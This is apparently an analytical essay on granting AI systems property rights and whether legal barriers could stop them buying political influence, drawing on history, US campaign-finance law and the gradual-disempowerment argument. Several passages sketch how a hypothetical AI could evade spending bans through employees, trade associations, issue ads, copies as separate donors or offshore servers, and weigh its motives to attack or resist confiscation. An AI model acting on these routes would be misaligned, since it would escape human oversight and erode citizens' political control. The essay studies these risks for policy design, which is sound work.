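Such property used to be much less safe. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted 1,535 foreign-owned firms that 76 developing countries took over between 1960 and 1976. Oil and mining companies were frequent targets. Such seizures became rare in the 1980s, when many of the same countries were short of capital and wanted investors back. In 1972 Uganda's ruler, Idi Amin, expelled most of the country's Asian minority and seized their businesses, even though the economy depended on them. As Salib and Goldstein say, governments usually have good reason not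 to seize property like this, but some have done it.

The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon explained in 1971 why mines were so exposed. A government that wants a mine has to offer good terms, because the company can go elsewhere. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move it, so the government can demand higher taxes. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. A data centre is exposed in the same way, though its chips lose their value within a few years and their owner can stop replacing them.

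Foreign investors also have protectors. More than 2,000 treaties protecting foreign investment are in force, and most let an investor bring a claim against the host government before an international tribunal. Investors' home governments can help too. When Argentina seized most of the oil company YPF from its Spanish owner, Repsol, in 2012, Spain retaliated by restricting imports of Argentine biodiesel, and in 2014 Argentina agreed to pay about $5 billion. These protections can fail. Russia has refused to pay the $50 billion that a tribunal awarded in 2014 to the former owners of the oil company Yukos. They can also do great harm to the host country. In 1954 the United States backed a coup in Guatemala after the government had taken land from the American company United Fruit. The company had lobbied hard in Washington, though historians disagree about how much this mattered.

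An AI system that owned itself would have no home government unless some country chose to act as one. Countries might well compete to do so. A small state could attract AI wealth by promising to defend it abroad, and an AI-run company registered there might be able to use that state's investment treaties. The AI system's property would then be safer, even if it could not vote anywhere. But voters in other countries would face a foreign government that represented the AI system's interests, and they might not prefer this to a domestic lobby.

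### Insecure property and the search for power

These cases suggest a dilemma for anyone who wants AI systems to have economic rights but no political power. The less power the systems have, the more easily a government can take their property, and the stronger their motive to gain power. If humans let them gain it, their property will be safer, but humans will have more reason to fear them.

The same problem affects the game that Salib and Goldstein use to argue for peace. In their main version, a successful one-sided attack is worth 5,000 units to an AI system, and each round of trade is worth 3. Suppose that after every round there is a fixed chance that the government confiscates the system's property and trade ends for good, but that the system keeps the benefit of what it has earned so far. If the chance is 1 in 100, trade lasts 100 rounds on average and is worth 300 units. In general,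 the system's expected earnings are 3 divided by the chance of confiscation, so they exceed the value of the attack only if that chance is below 0.06% a round, or about 3% a year if a round lasts a week.

The units are arbitrary, and with the smaller numbers in the paper's appendix (10 for an attack and 4 for a round of trade), the system could tolerate a 40% chance of confiscation each round. These figures are not forecasts. But trade keeps the peace only if the AI system expects it to continue, and a risk of confiscation shortens the time it can expect trade to last.

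The ban that Salib and Goldstein suggest on AI systems investing in political influence would work worst when a government was most hostile to AI systems. A system that expected its property to be safe might accept the ban as a fair condition of owning it. A system that expected a heavy new tax would have much more to gain from breaking the ban, just as New Christians kept paying for pardons and exemptions while the Inquisition could ruin them.

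More secure property would reduce the motive to seek political influence but not remove it. The East India Company wanted protection against the crown, but it also wanted to keep competitors out of Asia. An AI system whose property was perfectly safe could still seek influence to get cheaper electricity or weaker regulation.

The Dutch owners of English debt needed no political power of their own because English voters held the same asset. Similarly, if AI systems mostly held government bonds and shares in ordinary companies, a legislature would find it harder to hurt them without also hurting pensioners. This would give them little protection against a tax aimed specifically at AI owners, such as the tax on chips in the earlier example.

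### Other protectors and the choice of cases

One objection is that property doesn't depend on its owner's power. In *The case for AI property rights*, the blogger guive asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to allow it, and would easily win a war. He thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would fear losing their own property next, and would stop working and investing. On this account, AI systems' property would be safe as long as it was held under the same system as everyone else's.

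This fear is surely part of the explanation. But Alaska is a poor test, because Alaskans vote and have two senators. The Cherokee, whom guive also discusses, are a better one. They held their land under treaties with the United States, but they had no vote in American elections. Many had taken up modern farming, as federal policy encouraged. In the 1830s the federal government forced most of them to move to what is now Oklahoma, and white Americans did not conclude that their own farms were in danger. guive argues that the removal harmed the United States in another way, by making other tribes less willing to believe American promises.

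He expects expropriation to be most likely when two sharply separate groups meet and one is much stronger. He is mainly concerned with AI systems taking from humans, but the same reasoning applies to humans taking from AI systems. Voters who saw AI systems as a separate group could tax them without worrying about their own savings. Voters would find it harder to see AI systems as separate if many different ones worked inside companies that also had human owners and staff.

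Another objection is that relying on famous cases makes property without political rights look more dangerous than it was. People remember the Thirty and the Inquisition because they were terrible. Metics lived in Athens for generations before and after the Thirty, who ruled for only about eight months, and most metics kept their property. English widows and single women owned property for centuries without a vote, but historians had little reason to write about a widow who collected her rents undisturbed. There is also some bias in the other direction, because groups that lost everything early never became rich enough to attract much notice.

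For most of history, few people could vote, so the lack of a vote cannot explain why a government robbed one group and spared another. The victims in Athens and Portugal were also rich, easy to identify and already under suspicion. AI systems with large fortunes would fit that description well.

None of these groups owned most of the wealth in its country. The Windfall Trust essay imagines an economy in which AI systems consume half of all resources. A government would gain far more from confiscating that much wealth than the Thirty gained from a few dozen metics. But it would also depend on the owners for much of its revenue, and they would have far more to spend on stopping the confiscation.

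## Legal barriers between wealth and politics

A government that feared rich AI systems could let them keep their money but forbid them to spend it on politics. Premise 5 of the conversion argument is that such barriers cannot hold. Nobody has tried one on AI systems, but lawmakers have tried them on foreigners, charities, companies and the medieval Church, with mixed results.

### Why block the exchange at all

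The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that different kinds of goods should change hands in different ways. Money should buy cars and holidays, but not court verdicts or votes. Walzer called a trade that society forbids for this reason a blocked exchange, and he listed political influence among the things that should not be for sale. During the American Civil War, a man drafted into the Union army could avoid serving by paying $300. Many people thought the government should not sell exemptions, and Congress soon restricted the practice.

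Walzer did not object to one person owning a bigger boat than another, as long as the owner didn't also get better treatment in court or more say over the law. Salib and Goldstein similarly would let AI systems grow rich but stop them from buying influence. Walzer was less confident that such barriers would work. He wrote that money "seeps across all boundaries", and he thought that owning a large enough business gives someone power over other people that laws against bribery would not remove.

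A billionaire and a cleaner have the same legal right to lobby a senator, but the billionaire can do far more with it. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that a just society must protect the "fair value" of political liberties, so that people with similar ability and motivation have roughly the same chance of influencing policy, however rich they are. He singled out political liberties because room for public debate is limited, and people who can pay for more of it crowd out everyone else. AI systems are not citizens, so on this view they have no claim to any of that room, and any influence they bought would leave citizens with less.

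Rawls supported limits on donations and public funding for campaigns. He also wanted property ownership spread widely, because he thought very unequal ownership would let a few people control political life. He would therefore have worried about an economy in which AI systems consumed half of all resources, whatever its election laws. The US Supreme Court does not accept equalizing influence as a reason to limit campaign spending, so American barriers need another legal basis.

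### A condition on owning property

Salib and Goldstein would make AI systems' economic rights depend on certain duties, including a duty to avoid "investments in political influence or weapons". They want to keep AI systems from becoming impossible for humans to restrain. To make the duty enforceable, they suggest that AI systems could be required to log how they use computing power, disclose information to regulators and hand over copies of their weights. A regulator might then discover, for example, that a system had been drafting amendments to an energy bill, whereas regulators have no comparable record of what human lobbyists do.

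Congress could probably impose this duty on AI systems that owned themselves, if courts held that such systems had no right to free speech. Deciding what the duty covers is harder. Donating to a super PAC is clearly an investment in political influence. Paying for a hospital wing, funding a test case or building a data centre in an important senator's state can also bring influence, but a duty broad enough to cover these would stop a lot of ordinary business. It would also need an exception for some contact with officials. If an AI system could not tell the finance ministry that a proposed tax would ruin it, it would have less reason to think its property was safe.

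### The ban on foreign money

The closest existing rule is the federal ban on election spending by foreign nationals, which exempts permanent residents. It covers federal, state and local elections, and the FEC notes that a violation can bring up to five years in prison.

Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working temporarily in New York, wanted to donate to candidates and hand out flyers supporting President Obama's re-election. In *Bluman v. Federal Election Com'n* (2011), a three-judge court ruled that Congress could stop him. Brett Kavanaugh, not yet on the Supreme Court, wrote in the court's opinion that foreign citizens have no constitutional right to take part in "activities of democratic self-government". According to the FEC's summary, the court relied on a long line of cases that let governments bar foreign citizens from voting, sitting on juries or working as police officers. The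 Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2012 without writing an opinion.

Bluman v. FEC is probably the best American precedent for keeping AI systems out of election spending. It depends on who belongs to the political community, so Congress would not have to argue that AI systems had too much influence or were bribing anyone. Bluman, a plaintiff, had pointed out that children and companies may spend money on elections even though they cannot vote. Kavanaugh replied that they are members of the American political community. An AI system that owned itself probably would not be a member, but the precedent does much less to restrict an AI-run company with American shareholders, which probably would be.

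The *Bluman* precedent may also be fragile. *Contextualizing Corruption*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that the decision relies on cases from a more xenophobic period and conflicts with *Citizens United*, which condemned rules that treat speakers differently because of who they are. A court that overturned *Bluman* for these reasons would presumably be sceptical of a similar ban on AI systems.

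Under the foreign ban, an FEC regulation also bars foreign nationals from taking part in decisions about a company's election spending, so the American branch of a Japanese carmaker may run a PAC only if Americans make the PAC's decisions. Congress could bar AI systems from such decisions too, and that rule would cover AI-run companies with human shareholders. But it would be as easy to evade as Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers, because humans could approve whatever the AI system recommended.

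Minnesota went further and barred election spending by any company in which one foreign investor held at least 1% or foreign investors together held at least 5%. A federal judge blocked the law in December 2023, before it took effect. MPR News' *Judge halts Minnesota law barring donations by businesses* (2023) reports that he accepted preventing foreign influence as a compelling aim but found that the state had no evidence that minority foreign shareholders ever controlled a company's political spending. A law on AI-run companies would therefore be safer from a similar challenge if it applied only where an AI system had made the spending decisions. Officials would need access to company records to prove that.

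### The bargain with charities

American charities pay no income tax, and their donors can deduct gifts. In return, charities may not campaign for candidates, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of what they do. In *Regan v. Taxation with Representation* (1983), a group that wanted to lobby on tax policy argued that the lobbying limit violated its right to free speech. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that Congress had only declined to subsidise the group's lobbying, not prohibited it.

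The Court pointed out that the group could lobby through a separate organisation whose donors got no deduction. Three justices thought the rule was constitutional only because this alternative existed. Many large charities have a lobbying organisation of this kind. The rule therefore stops charities from lobbying with subsidised money, but the same people can still lobby with other money.

An AI system that broke Salib and Goldstein's condition could lose the right to own anything, whereas a charity that breaks its bargain loses only a tax break. If AI systems have no constitutional rights, Congress can attach any conditions it likes. If they have some, *Regan* would support a milder condition, such as a lower tax rate for AI systems that stay out of politics, much more strongly than the loss of all their property. But the milder condition works only for systems that value the tax break more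 than the influence. An AI system would give up a $5 million tax saving for influence worth $50 million.

Enforcement has been weak too. The Internal Revenue Service is known to have revoked only one church's tax exemption over campaigning, although pastors have openly endorsed candidates for years to provoke a test case. In 2025 the agency told a court that the campaigning ban did not cover endorsements a church made to its own congregation during services.

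### Companies without the power to spend

In 1912 Montana voters banned company spending on elections, after rich mine owners known as the Copper Kings had dominated the state's politics for decades. The US Supreme Court struck the ban down in 2012 because of *Citizens United*. In November 2026 Montanans passed Initiative 194 with about 65% in favour (Thomas, 2026, *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*).

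Montana's initiative is framed as a limit on corporate powers, not a ban on speech. Companies get their legal powers from the state, and under the initiative those powers do not include spending money on elections. Skadden's *Michigan And Montana Voters Approve Ballot Measures Further Restricting Corporate Political Spending* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the rule also covers trusts, partnerships, non-profits and unincorporated associations. A company that spends anyway loses the privileges Montana gave it, including limited liability and perpetual life, until it gives up an amount equal to what it spent and promises to comply.

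The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court blocks it. Opponents including the Montana Republican Party and the Frontier Institute filed the first lawsuit less than 48 hours after the vote. The Frontier Institute, a think tank, fears that even its scorecards on legislators could break the law (Thomas 2026, *Lawsuit Challenges Montana Anti-Dark Money Initiative Days After Voters Approve It*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Liberty Justice Center have also sued. No court had ruled as of the start of December 2026. The state's attorney general says that the initiative plainly violates the First Amendment and that he will not defend it, though he will enforce it until a court decides (Yellowstone Public Radio, *Knudsen won’t defend I-194’s constitutionality*, 2026).

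Hawaii passed a similar law, Act 11, in May 2026, and it is due to take effect in July 2027. Two challenges were awaiting rulings in mid-November, according to Wing's *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (2026), which is published by a group that supports the law. In one, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the state is silencing businesses and non-profits (*U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights*, 2026). The courts may well agree, because Massachusetts lost in *Bellotti* even though it too had created the companies whose spending it restricted.

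The theory would be easier to defend if it applied only to AI systems and to companies without human members. Opponents could not then complain that the state was silencing the citizens who formed the company. A narrow law would also not affect think tanks and chambers of commerce, and much of the case against Montana's initiative is about them.

Montana's penalty would need to change, however. Losing limited liability deters shareholders because creditors can then come after their houses. An AI-run company with no members has no shareholders to deter, although the threat of losing perpetual life could still deter the company itself. The initiative also exempts individuals and political committees. According to UA.News' *Montana approves limits on corporate election spending*, Elon Musk could still spend his own money in Montana while Tesla and SpaceX could not. The human owners of an AI-run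 company could likewise spend their dividends on Montana elections.

### Disclosure and AI labels

A government that cannot stop AI systems from spending on politics could at least make them identify themselves. It could require political advertisements to say when an AI system paid for them, and require an AI system that writes to a legislator to say what it is and whose interests it serves. The Supreme Court has been much more willing to uphold disclosure requirements than bans. Disclosure would also matter more than usual while so many voters distrust AI, because a candidate might not want an AI system's help if everyone knew about it. It would matter less if premise 4 is right and people gradually stop objecting to AI involvement.

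Labeling requirements also face legal limits. A 2025 Montana law restricts AI-made images of candidates shortly before elections. In September 2026, a federal judge barred the state from enforcing it against a political committee that had mailed altered pictures of candidates with Pride flags. Idaho State Journal's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* explains that the law treated equally deceptive images differently depending on whether they attacked or flattered a candidate. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026) adds that the judge objected partly to the law's exceptions for satire and parody. A rule based only on whether an AI system had paid for the message would avoid these problems, because it would not depend on what the message said.

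Labels are easy to remove when an AI system communicates through people. In 2017 an American regulator asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Internet providers had paid for a campaign that submitted 8.5 million of them, many under the names of people who never agreed to it. The regulator repealed the rule long before the attorney general finished the investigation, which took about four years.

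### Ways round a ban

AI systems could legally pay humans for ordinary work, and those humans could spend their wages on politics. Paying someone back for a political donation is a crime, but an employer rarely needs to do so for employees to donate to the candidates it favors. In *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?* (2020), Ilona Babenko, Viktar Fedaseyeu and Song Zhang found that employees gave about three times as much money to candidates their chief executive supported as to other candidates. Employees' donations also changed when a new chief executive took over. People who would lose their jobs if the state took their AI employer's property would have their own reasons to donate to the AI system's allies.

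Money can also pass through organisations. A ban might stop an AI system from giving to a super PAC but let it pay fees to a trade association, which could then give to the super PAC. Lawmakers who want to prevent this have to extend the ban to many people and organisations connected to the donor. Michigan's Proposal 2, which voters approved in November 2026 with 81% in favour, will stop companies with large government contracts from giving to state candidates. According to Skadden, the ban also covers the contractor's directors, senior officers, their close relatives, its agents, large subcontractors and any organisation that the company finances or controls. It also covers anyone who owns at least 5% of the company, but the wording seems to include only human owners, so an AI system with a 40% stake could fall outside it.

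Issue advertising is harder to stop. "Vote against Senator Smith" counts as election spending, but "Tell Senator Smith to stop attacking data centre jobs" may not, even a week before the election. This distinction comes from *Buckley*, and federal law closes only part of the gap, mainly for broadcast advertisements that name a candidate shortly before a vote. Campaign Legal Center's *Kavanaugh Decision Created Opening for Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* criticises *Bluman* for reading the foreign ban in the same way, so that foreigners can pay for hostile advertisements if they avoid phrases like "vote for". In 2021 the FEC decided that the ban also does not cover referendums, in a case about a foreign-owned mining company that had paid to oppose a Montana initiative on mining.

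Michigan's Proposal 2 would have required groups that run issue advertisements mentioning candidates to register and disclose their finances. On December 2, 2026, a federal judge blocked this part of the law for 28 days in a suit by the Mackinac Center, a think tank. Michigan Public's *Federal judge suspends part of Michigan ‘money out of politics’ law* (2026) quotes him saying the rule seemed to reach "anyone engaged in issue discussion at any time". CBS News' *Federal judge grants temporary restraining order to Mackinac Center against Proposal 2* says the two sides were due to argue over a longer order later that month. A rule that applied only to AI systems would be narrower, but groups paid by AI systems could still claim the same protection as the Mackinac Center.

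An AI system could also operate from a place without the ban. Montana tries to prevent this by treating any outside company that spends on its elections as if it did business in the state. That may work against a Delaware company, which a Montana court can fine, but it would do little to stop an AI system that kept its servers and money in an uncooperative country and bought advertisements on websites that Montanans read.

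### Ten thousand donors

Limits on individual donations depend on donors being hard to create. The table applies the federal limits for the 2025–2026 election cycle to 10,000 copies of an AI system, as if the law treated each copy as a separate person with its own money. The limits apply separately to the primary and the general election (Inside Political Law 2025, *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026*). The FEC adjusts them for inflation every odd-numbered year (Akin Gump 2025, *FEC Issues New Federal Political Contribution Limits for 2025-2026 Election Cycle*), so they should rise slightly in early 2027.

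| What the limit covers | One donor | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts small enough that a campaign need not name the donor, per election cycle | $200 | $2 million |
| One candidate, one election | $3,500 | $35 million |
| One candidate, primary and general election | $7,000 | $70 million |
| One national party committee, one year | $44,300 | $443 million |

The copies would still need the money, but they wouldn't need to find thousands of humans who agreed with them. Having to find those people makes it hard for a human billionaire to get around the same limits.

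Congress could make all copies of an AI system share one contribution limit, as it does for related companies' PACs, but it would then have to define a copy. If only systems with identical weights counted as copies, changing a single weight would make two systems separate donors. If every system descended from the same model counted as one donor, millions of systems that worked for different people and pursued different goals would have to share a $3,500 limit. A rule based on coordination would miss copies that never communicated, even though ten thousand systems with the same goals and information would probably choose the same candidate.

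Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to reproduce without oversight, because their numbers could quickly exceed the human population. Their proposal isn't aimed at political donations, but if each new copy needed a licence, regulators could at least count the donors. Banning all donations by AI systems would be even simpler, because making more copies would not increase the total they could give. AI systems could still make independent expenditures, which are not capped, if the law allowed them to.

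### How large the fine must be

A ban deters an AI system only if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the expected gain. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard calculation in 1968. Suppose illegal political spending would bring an AI system influence worth $50 million, and regilators have a 10% chance of catching it. The expected penalty is then 10% of the fine, so the fine must be more than $500 million to deter the system. If regulators could also undo the influence whenever they caught the system, a fine of more than $450 million would be enough, because the system would keep the influence only 90% of the time, for an expected gain of $45 million.

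Fines under American election law are far too small to offset what an AI system could gain by breaking it. For a deliberate violation, the FEC can usually seek at most twice the amount involved, or ten times if someone gave the money in another person's name. If an AI system illegally spent $5 million to gain influence worth $50 million, the largest fines would be $10 million and $50 million. At a 10% chance of detection, it would pay an average of $1 million or $5 million. Prison, the other penalty for humans, has no obvious equivalent for software.

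Salib and Goldstein note that courts usually base damages on harm, but buying influence may do no immediate harm that a court could measure. They would instead base the penalty on how useful the violation was to an AI system trying to become too powerful to govern. They expect such penalties to look severe, but think highly competent systems could obey the rules easily enough.

Their rule needs two changes to work against lobbying. It doesn't account for undetected violations, so a system with a 90% chance of escaping could still expect to gain from breaking the law. It also bases the penalty on the wrong benefit, which is how much closer the system comes to being ungovernable. An AI system that used bribery to get cheaper electricity might gain $50 million but face only a small penalty, because it had come no closer to being ungovernable. A better starting point would be a penalty equal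 to everything the system gained, divided by the chance of catching it.

Even the right fine may be impossible to collect. An AI system that owned only $200 million could not pay a $500 million fine. It could lose at most $200 million if caught, or $20 million on average, so regulators would have to raise the chance of detection above 25% to deter it. The logs that Salib and Goldstein propose would help more than larger fines. Regulators could also threaten to revoke the system's right to trade, but a system that expected to lose everything would have the same reason to fight as it had before it got any rights.

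Large fines would also endanger innocent systems. In the earlier example with one round of trade a week, trade kept the peace only if an AI system's yearly risk of confiscation was below about 3%. If mistaken fines ruined more than about 3% of innocent systems each year, the barrier would undermine the peace that economic rights were supposed to bring.

### What spending bans have changed

Before 2010, about half of American states banned companies from spending independently on state elections. *Citizens United* ended all of those bans at once, creating a natural experiment in which researchers can compare what happened next in those states with what happened in the others.

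Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams did this for state legislative elections in *The Business of American Democracy* (2016), and estimated that the end of the bans raised Republican candidates' chances of winning a seat by about four percentage points. That is a substantial effect, but 2010 was an unusually good year for Republicans, and they might have gained more in states such as Wisconsin and Michigan than elsewhere even if the bans had stayed. An earlier study by Raymond La Raja and Brian Schaffner compared states with and without bans over several decades before the ruling, and found little difference in how well either party did.

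Laws seem to have changed less than election results. In *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy* (2023), Cailin Slattery, Alisa Tazhitdinova and Sarah Robinson examined tax rates, special tax breaks and tax revenue in the ten years after *Citizens United*. They could not detect a meaningful effect on any of them. Companies care a great deal about tax, so this is fairly good evidence that the old spending bans had less effect than their supporters thought. But companies in states with bans could lobby throughout the period, and most could give through PACs, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a law blocked every form of corporate political influence.

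Brazil made the opposite change. Its Supreme Court banned company donations in September 2015, during a huge corruption scandal involving the state oil company and its construction contractors. Companies had supplied most of the money for the 2014 campaigns. After the ban, some business money still reached campaigns through individuals. People could give up to 10% of their previous year's income, which favoured the rich, and Rubens Ometto, chairman of the fuel and sugar company Cosan, was among the largest individual donors in 2018. Candidates could also fund their own campaigns, and the wealthy businessman João Doria spent millions of reais of his own money to win the 2016 São Paulo mayoral election.

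But taxpayers replaced much of the missing money. Congress set up a public campaign fund of about 1.7 billion reais for 2018, which grew to nearly 5 billion by 2022. Brazil also introduced spending limits, using a formula that made them stricter in some towns than in others. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz, Frederico Finan and Carlos Varjão compared these towns in the 2016 mayoral elections. They found that stricter limits increased the number of candidates, lowered their average wealth, and made sitting mayors less likely to be re-elected.

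The best evidence that a ban can reduce what donors get comes from Lithuania, which banned company donations in 2012. Audinga Baltrunaite found in *Political Contributions and Public Procurement* (2020) that after the ban, companies that had donated became about five percentage points less likely to win the government contracts they bid for, compared with other companies. Their donations had evidently helped them win contracts, and at least in the short run they didn't find another way to get that advantage.

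In *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (1999), Samuel Issacharoff and Pamela Karlan compared political money to water, which has to go somewhere when its path is blocked. They also warned that reforms tend to push it away from candidates and parties, whom voters can punish, and towards groups that nobody elected. Ometto's donations and the growth of issue advertising fit this description. The Lithuanian result fits less well, because the companies' advantage should have survived if their money had taken another route. Getting around a barrier takes money or effort, and some donors decide not to do it.

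These results are evidence against the strong form of premise 5, in which barriers achieve nothing. They are weaker evidence about AI systems, which might find ways around a barrier faster than a construction company does. It also helped a lot that legislators and judges in Brazil and Lithuania adopted the bans before the companies could stop them. A legislature that waited until AI systems were rich might find it harder to pass a ban.

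### Limits on wealth itself

No ban on political spending would reduce structural power, which doesn't depend on such spending. To reduce that power, the law would have to limit what AI systems own or how much a government depends on them.

Medieval England used law to limit how much land the Church could acquire. When a landowner died, his lord could collect a payment from the heir, and could take the land's income if the heir was a child. A monastery never died and never left a child as heir, so every gift of land to one deprived a lord of this income forever. Lawyers called this mortmain, or "dead hand". In 1279 Edward I's Statute of Mortmain banned such gifts. If a monastery took land anyway, the lord could seize it. If he failed to act within a year, the right passed to the lord above him and eventually to the king, so several people had a financial reason to enforce the ban.

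The Church found ways round the statute. Some monasteries arranged for donors to lose fake lawsuits to them, which Parliament banned in 1285. Donors also gave land to trustees who held it for a monastery's benefit, until Parliament extended the law to these arrangements in 1391. The king weakened the ban most, because he soon began selling licences to ignore it, which made it more like a tax. The Church still owned a large share of England's land when Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries in the 1530s, and the heads of the greatest monasteries sat in the House of Lords.

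Like monasteries, AI systems need never die or divide their property among heirs, so it is easy to argue for a similar limit on them. But a limit could damage Salib and Goldstein's plan. In their main example, an AI system does better by keeping the peace than by attacking only if it can eventually earn more than 5,000 units from trade. If the law let it earn only 2,000 in total, peace would never be the better choice. A limit on how much the system could hold at one time would do less harm, because the system could keep spending its earnings on its own goals and still earn more than 5,000 units over the years. Officials would then have to check that none of those goals was political.

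A government could instead limit its dependence on AI-run companies, for example by refusing to let them supply more than a third of the country's electricity or computing power. It would face the same temptation as English kings, because the companies would pay well for an exception. Companies could also move to places with looser rules. American states once restricted how large companies could grow and whether they could own each other, until New Jersey relaxed its rules in the late 1880s and attracted many of the biggest companies, including Standard Oil. Any limit applied to each AI system separately would have the same weakness as the limits on donations, because 10,000 copies could each hold the maximum.

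## Whether AI political influence would be harmful

If the legal barriers partly failed, AI systems that owned property would gain some influence over governments. The harm would depend on the systems' goals and on who would otherwise have had that influence. AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics, so denying AI systems economic rights would not keep the AI industry's money out of politics.

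### Why governments serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give one of the bleakest answers. They argue that governments serve people partly because people can vote and protest, and partly because governments need them. People pay taxes and staff the state's offices, and its soldiers and police can refuse orders. A government that wants a productive economy has to educate its citizens, and one that wants a loyal army can't treat soldiers' families too badly. They think this dependence may matter even more than elections, but that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

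AI could make companies and governments less dependent on people by doing the work people do now. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people could lose influence this way without an attack or a plot. Each company or government would replace people with AI because it was cheaper or better, and those that refused would fall behind their competitors.

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year in tax, $80 billion from ordinary people and $20 billion from AI-run companies. Suppose also that diverting electricity from homes and factories to data centres would lower people's tax payments by 10% and raise the AI-run companies' payments by 10%. The government would lose $8 billion and gain $2 billion, so it would have a financial reason to refuse. If AI-run companies paid the $80 billion and people paid the $20 billion, the same decision would leave the government $6 billion better off, so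 it would have a financial reason to approve it even if nobody lobbied. Voters could still object, but the government would forgo that $6 billion if it did what they wanted.

The nearest existing case is a rentier state, whose government lives on oil or similar income and needs little tax from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say such governments can become less responsive to most people while using their wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. Political scientists disagree about how often this happens. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic.

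Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. Other countries with well-established elections might cope with AI wealth as well as Norway has coped with oil. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army, and advanced AI might do those jobs too.

This argument creates a problem for the Windfall Trust essay's plan to redistribute AI wealth. People who used to fund the government would come to depend on its payments, which would give it more power over them at a time when they were losing their influence on it.

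Most of this could happen whoever owned the AI systems. If human shareholders owned every AI company, the government would still need ordinary workers less. If AI systems had economic rights, the government would depend on them instead of on human shareholders. Kulveit and colleagues list restrictions on AI ownership of assets among possible remedies, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. Companies would look for ways around them, and countries that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind those that didn't.

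*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. That may not hold in a democracy, because people losing their jobs might vote to slow AI down while their votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. But many governments eventually taxed and restricted tobacco heavily.

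### Losing influence without losing wealth

Some supporters of AI rights think that humans could give up much of their influence and still be better off. They compare AI systems to immigrants. When many people move to a country, existing residents have a smaller share of its wealth and political influence but may become richer by trading with the newcomers. On this view, people should fear a violent takeover by AI systems much more than a peaceful decline in humanity's share of power. The decline would stop being peaceful if AI systems subverted the law and politics until humans had no rights.

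Humans could become richer even as their share of the economy shrank. If that share fell from 100% to 20% while the economy grew tenfold, they would have twice as much as before. Political influence can't grow like that. A legislature passes one budget a year however large the economy is, and the more of that budget AI systems decide, the less humans do. If humans lost most of their political influence, their new wealth would depend on laws they no longer controlled.

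The comparison also leaves out some of the reasons immigration usually works. Immigrants need clean air and hospitals as much as everyone else, and their children often grow up as citizens. Immigrants can't copy themselves, and governments can decide how many to admit. AI systems might have much less in common with the people whose influence they diluted.

Both sides of this debate draw on the history of British landowners. Supporters of AI rights observe that landowners lost their dominance during the Industrial Revolution, yet many stayed rich, some by investing in industry. Kulveit and colleagues cite work that treats the same history as a warning that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly.

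Later events support the warning. In 1911 the House of Lords, where the great landowners sat, lost its power to block budgets. By 1919 the top rate of tax on inherited estates had reached 40%, and many families were selling their land. Most British people now see the landowners' decline as progress because most of the population gained from it. In the comparison with AI, humans are in the landowners' position, and the gains would go largely to AI systems.

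Other supporters of legal personhood would allow AI systems to lobby but are unsure about letting them vote. They argue that companies already lobby, that officials make better economic policy when they hear from everyone who takes part in the economy, and that research finds corporate lobbying has only small effects. They accept that AI systems, like companies, might lobby for favours at everyone else's expense. They are unsure about voting partly because nobody knows how to stop a system from copying itself to get more votes.

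This distinction between lobbying and voting offers less protection than it seems to. Each human voter has one vote regardless of wealth, but no similar rule limits lobbying. Copying would also increase AI systems' influence through lobbying, because each copy could found its own association and send its own staff to meet legislators.

### Whether exclusion would be a wrong

If an AI system had interests that mattered morally, keeping it out of politics could wrong it. The political theorist Robert Dahl argued in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that nearly every adult who is subject to a country's laws should have a say in them, because people can't safely rely on others to protect their interests. Emma, the imaginary AI system in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, would have no say in the laws that decided whether her owner could delete her. If rich AI systems could buy influence,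 they might use some of it to protect systems like her.

Nobody knows how to establish which AI systems, if any, have such interests. Even if some do, the objection gives little support to political spending, because money would give AI systems a voice in proportion to their wealth, regardless of how much the law affected them. A trading system that felt nothing might be worth billions and have far more influence than Emma, who might own nothing. Dahl's reasoning is a better argument for giving AI systems votes or representatives than for letting them fund super PACs.

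A government could also give AI systems a political voice that did not grow with their wealth or numbers. Puerto Rico's three million people elect one member of the US House of Representatives, who can speak, introduce bills and vote in committees but cannot vote on final passage. A legislature could create a similar seat for AI systems, and they could not gain more seats by copying themselves. Many Puerto Ricans consider their arrangement unfair, and Emma might feel the same about hers. Such a seat would still meet part of the moral objection without letting AI systems spend money on elections.

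### Lawful influence in Salib and Goldstein's model

AI systems that never attack anyone could still leave humans worse off, for example by lobbying for laws that give the AIs a larger share of the gains from trade. Salib and Goldstein's model cannot represent this because neither side can lobby in it. Once AI systems have contract rights, humans in the model can only attack, pay or refuse to pay, and the AIs can only attack, deliver or refuse to deliver.

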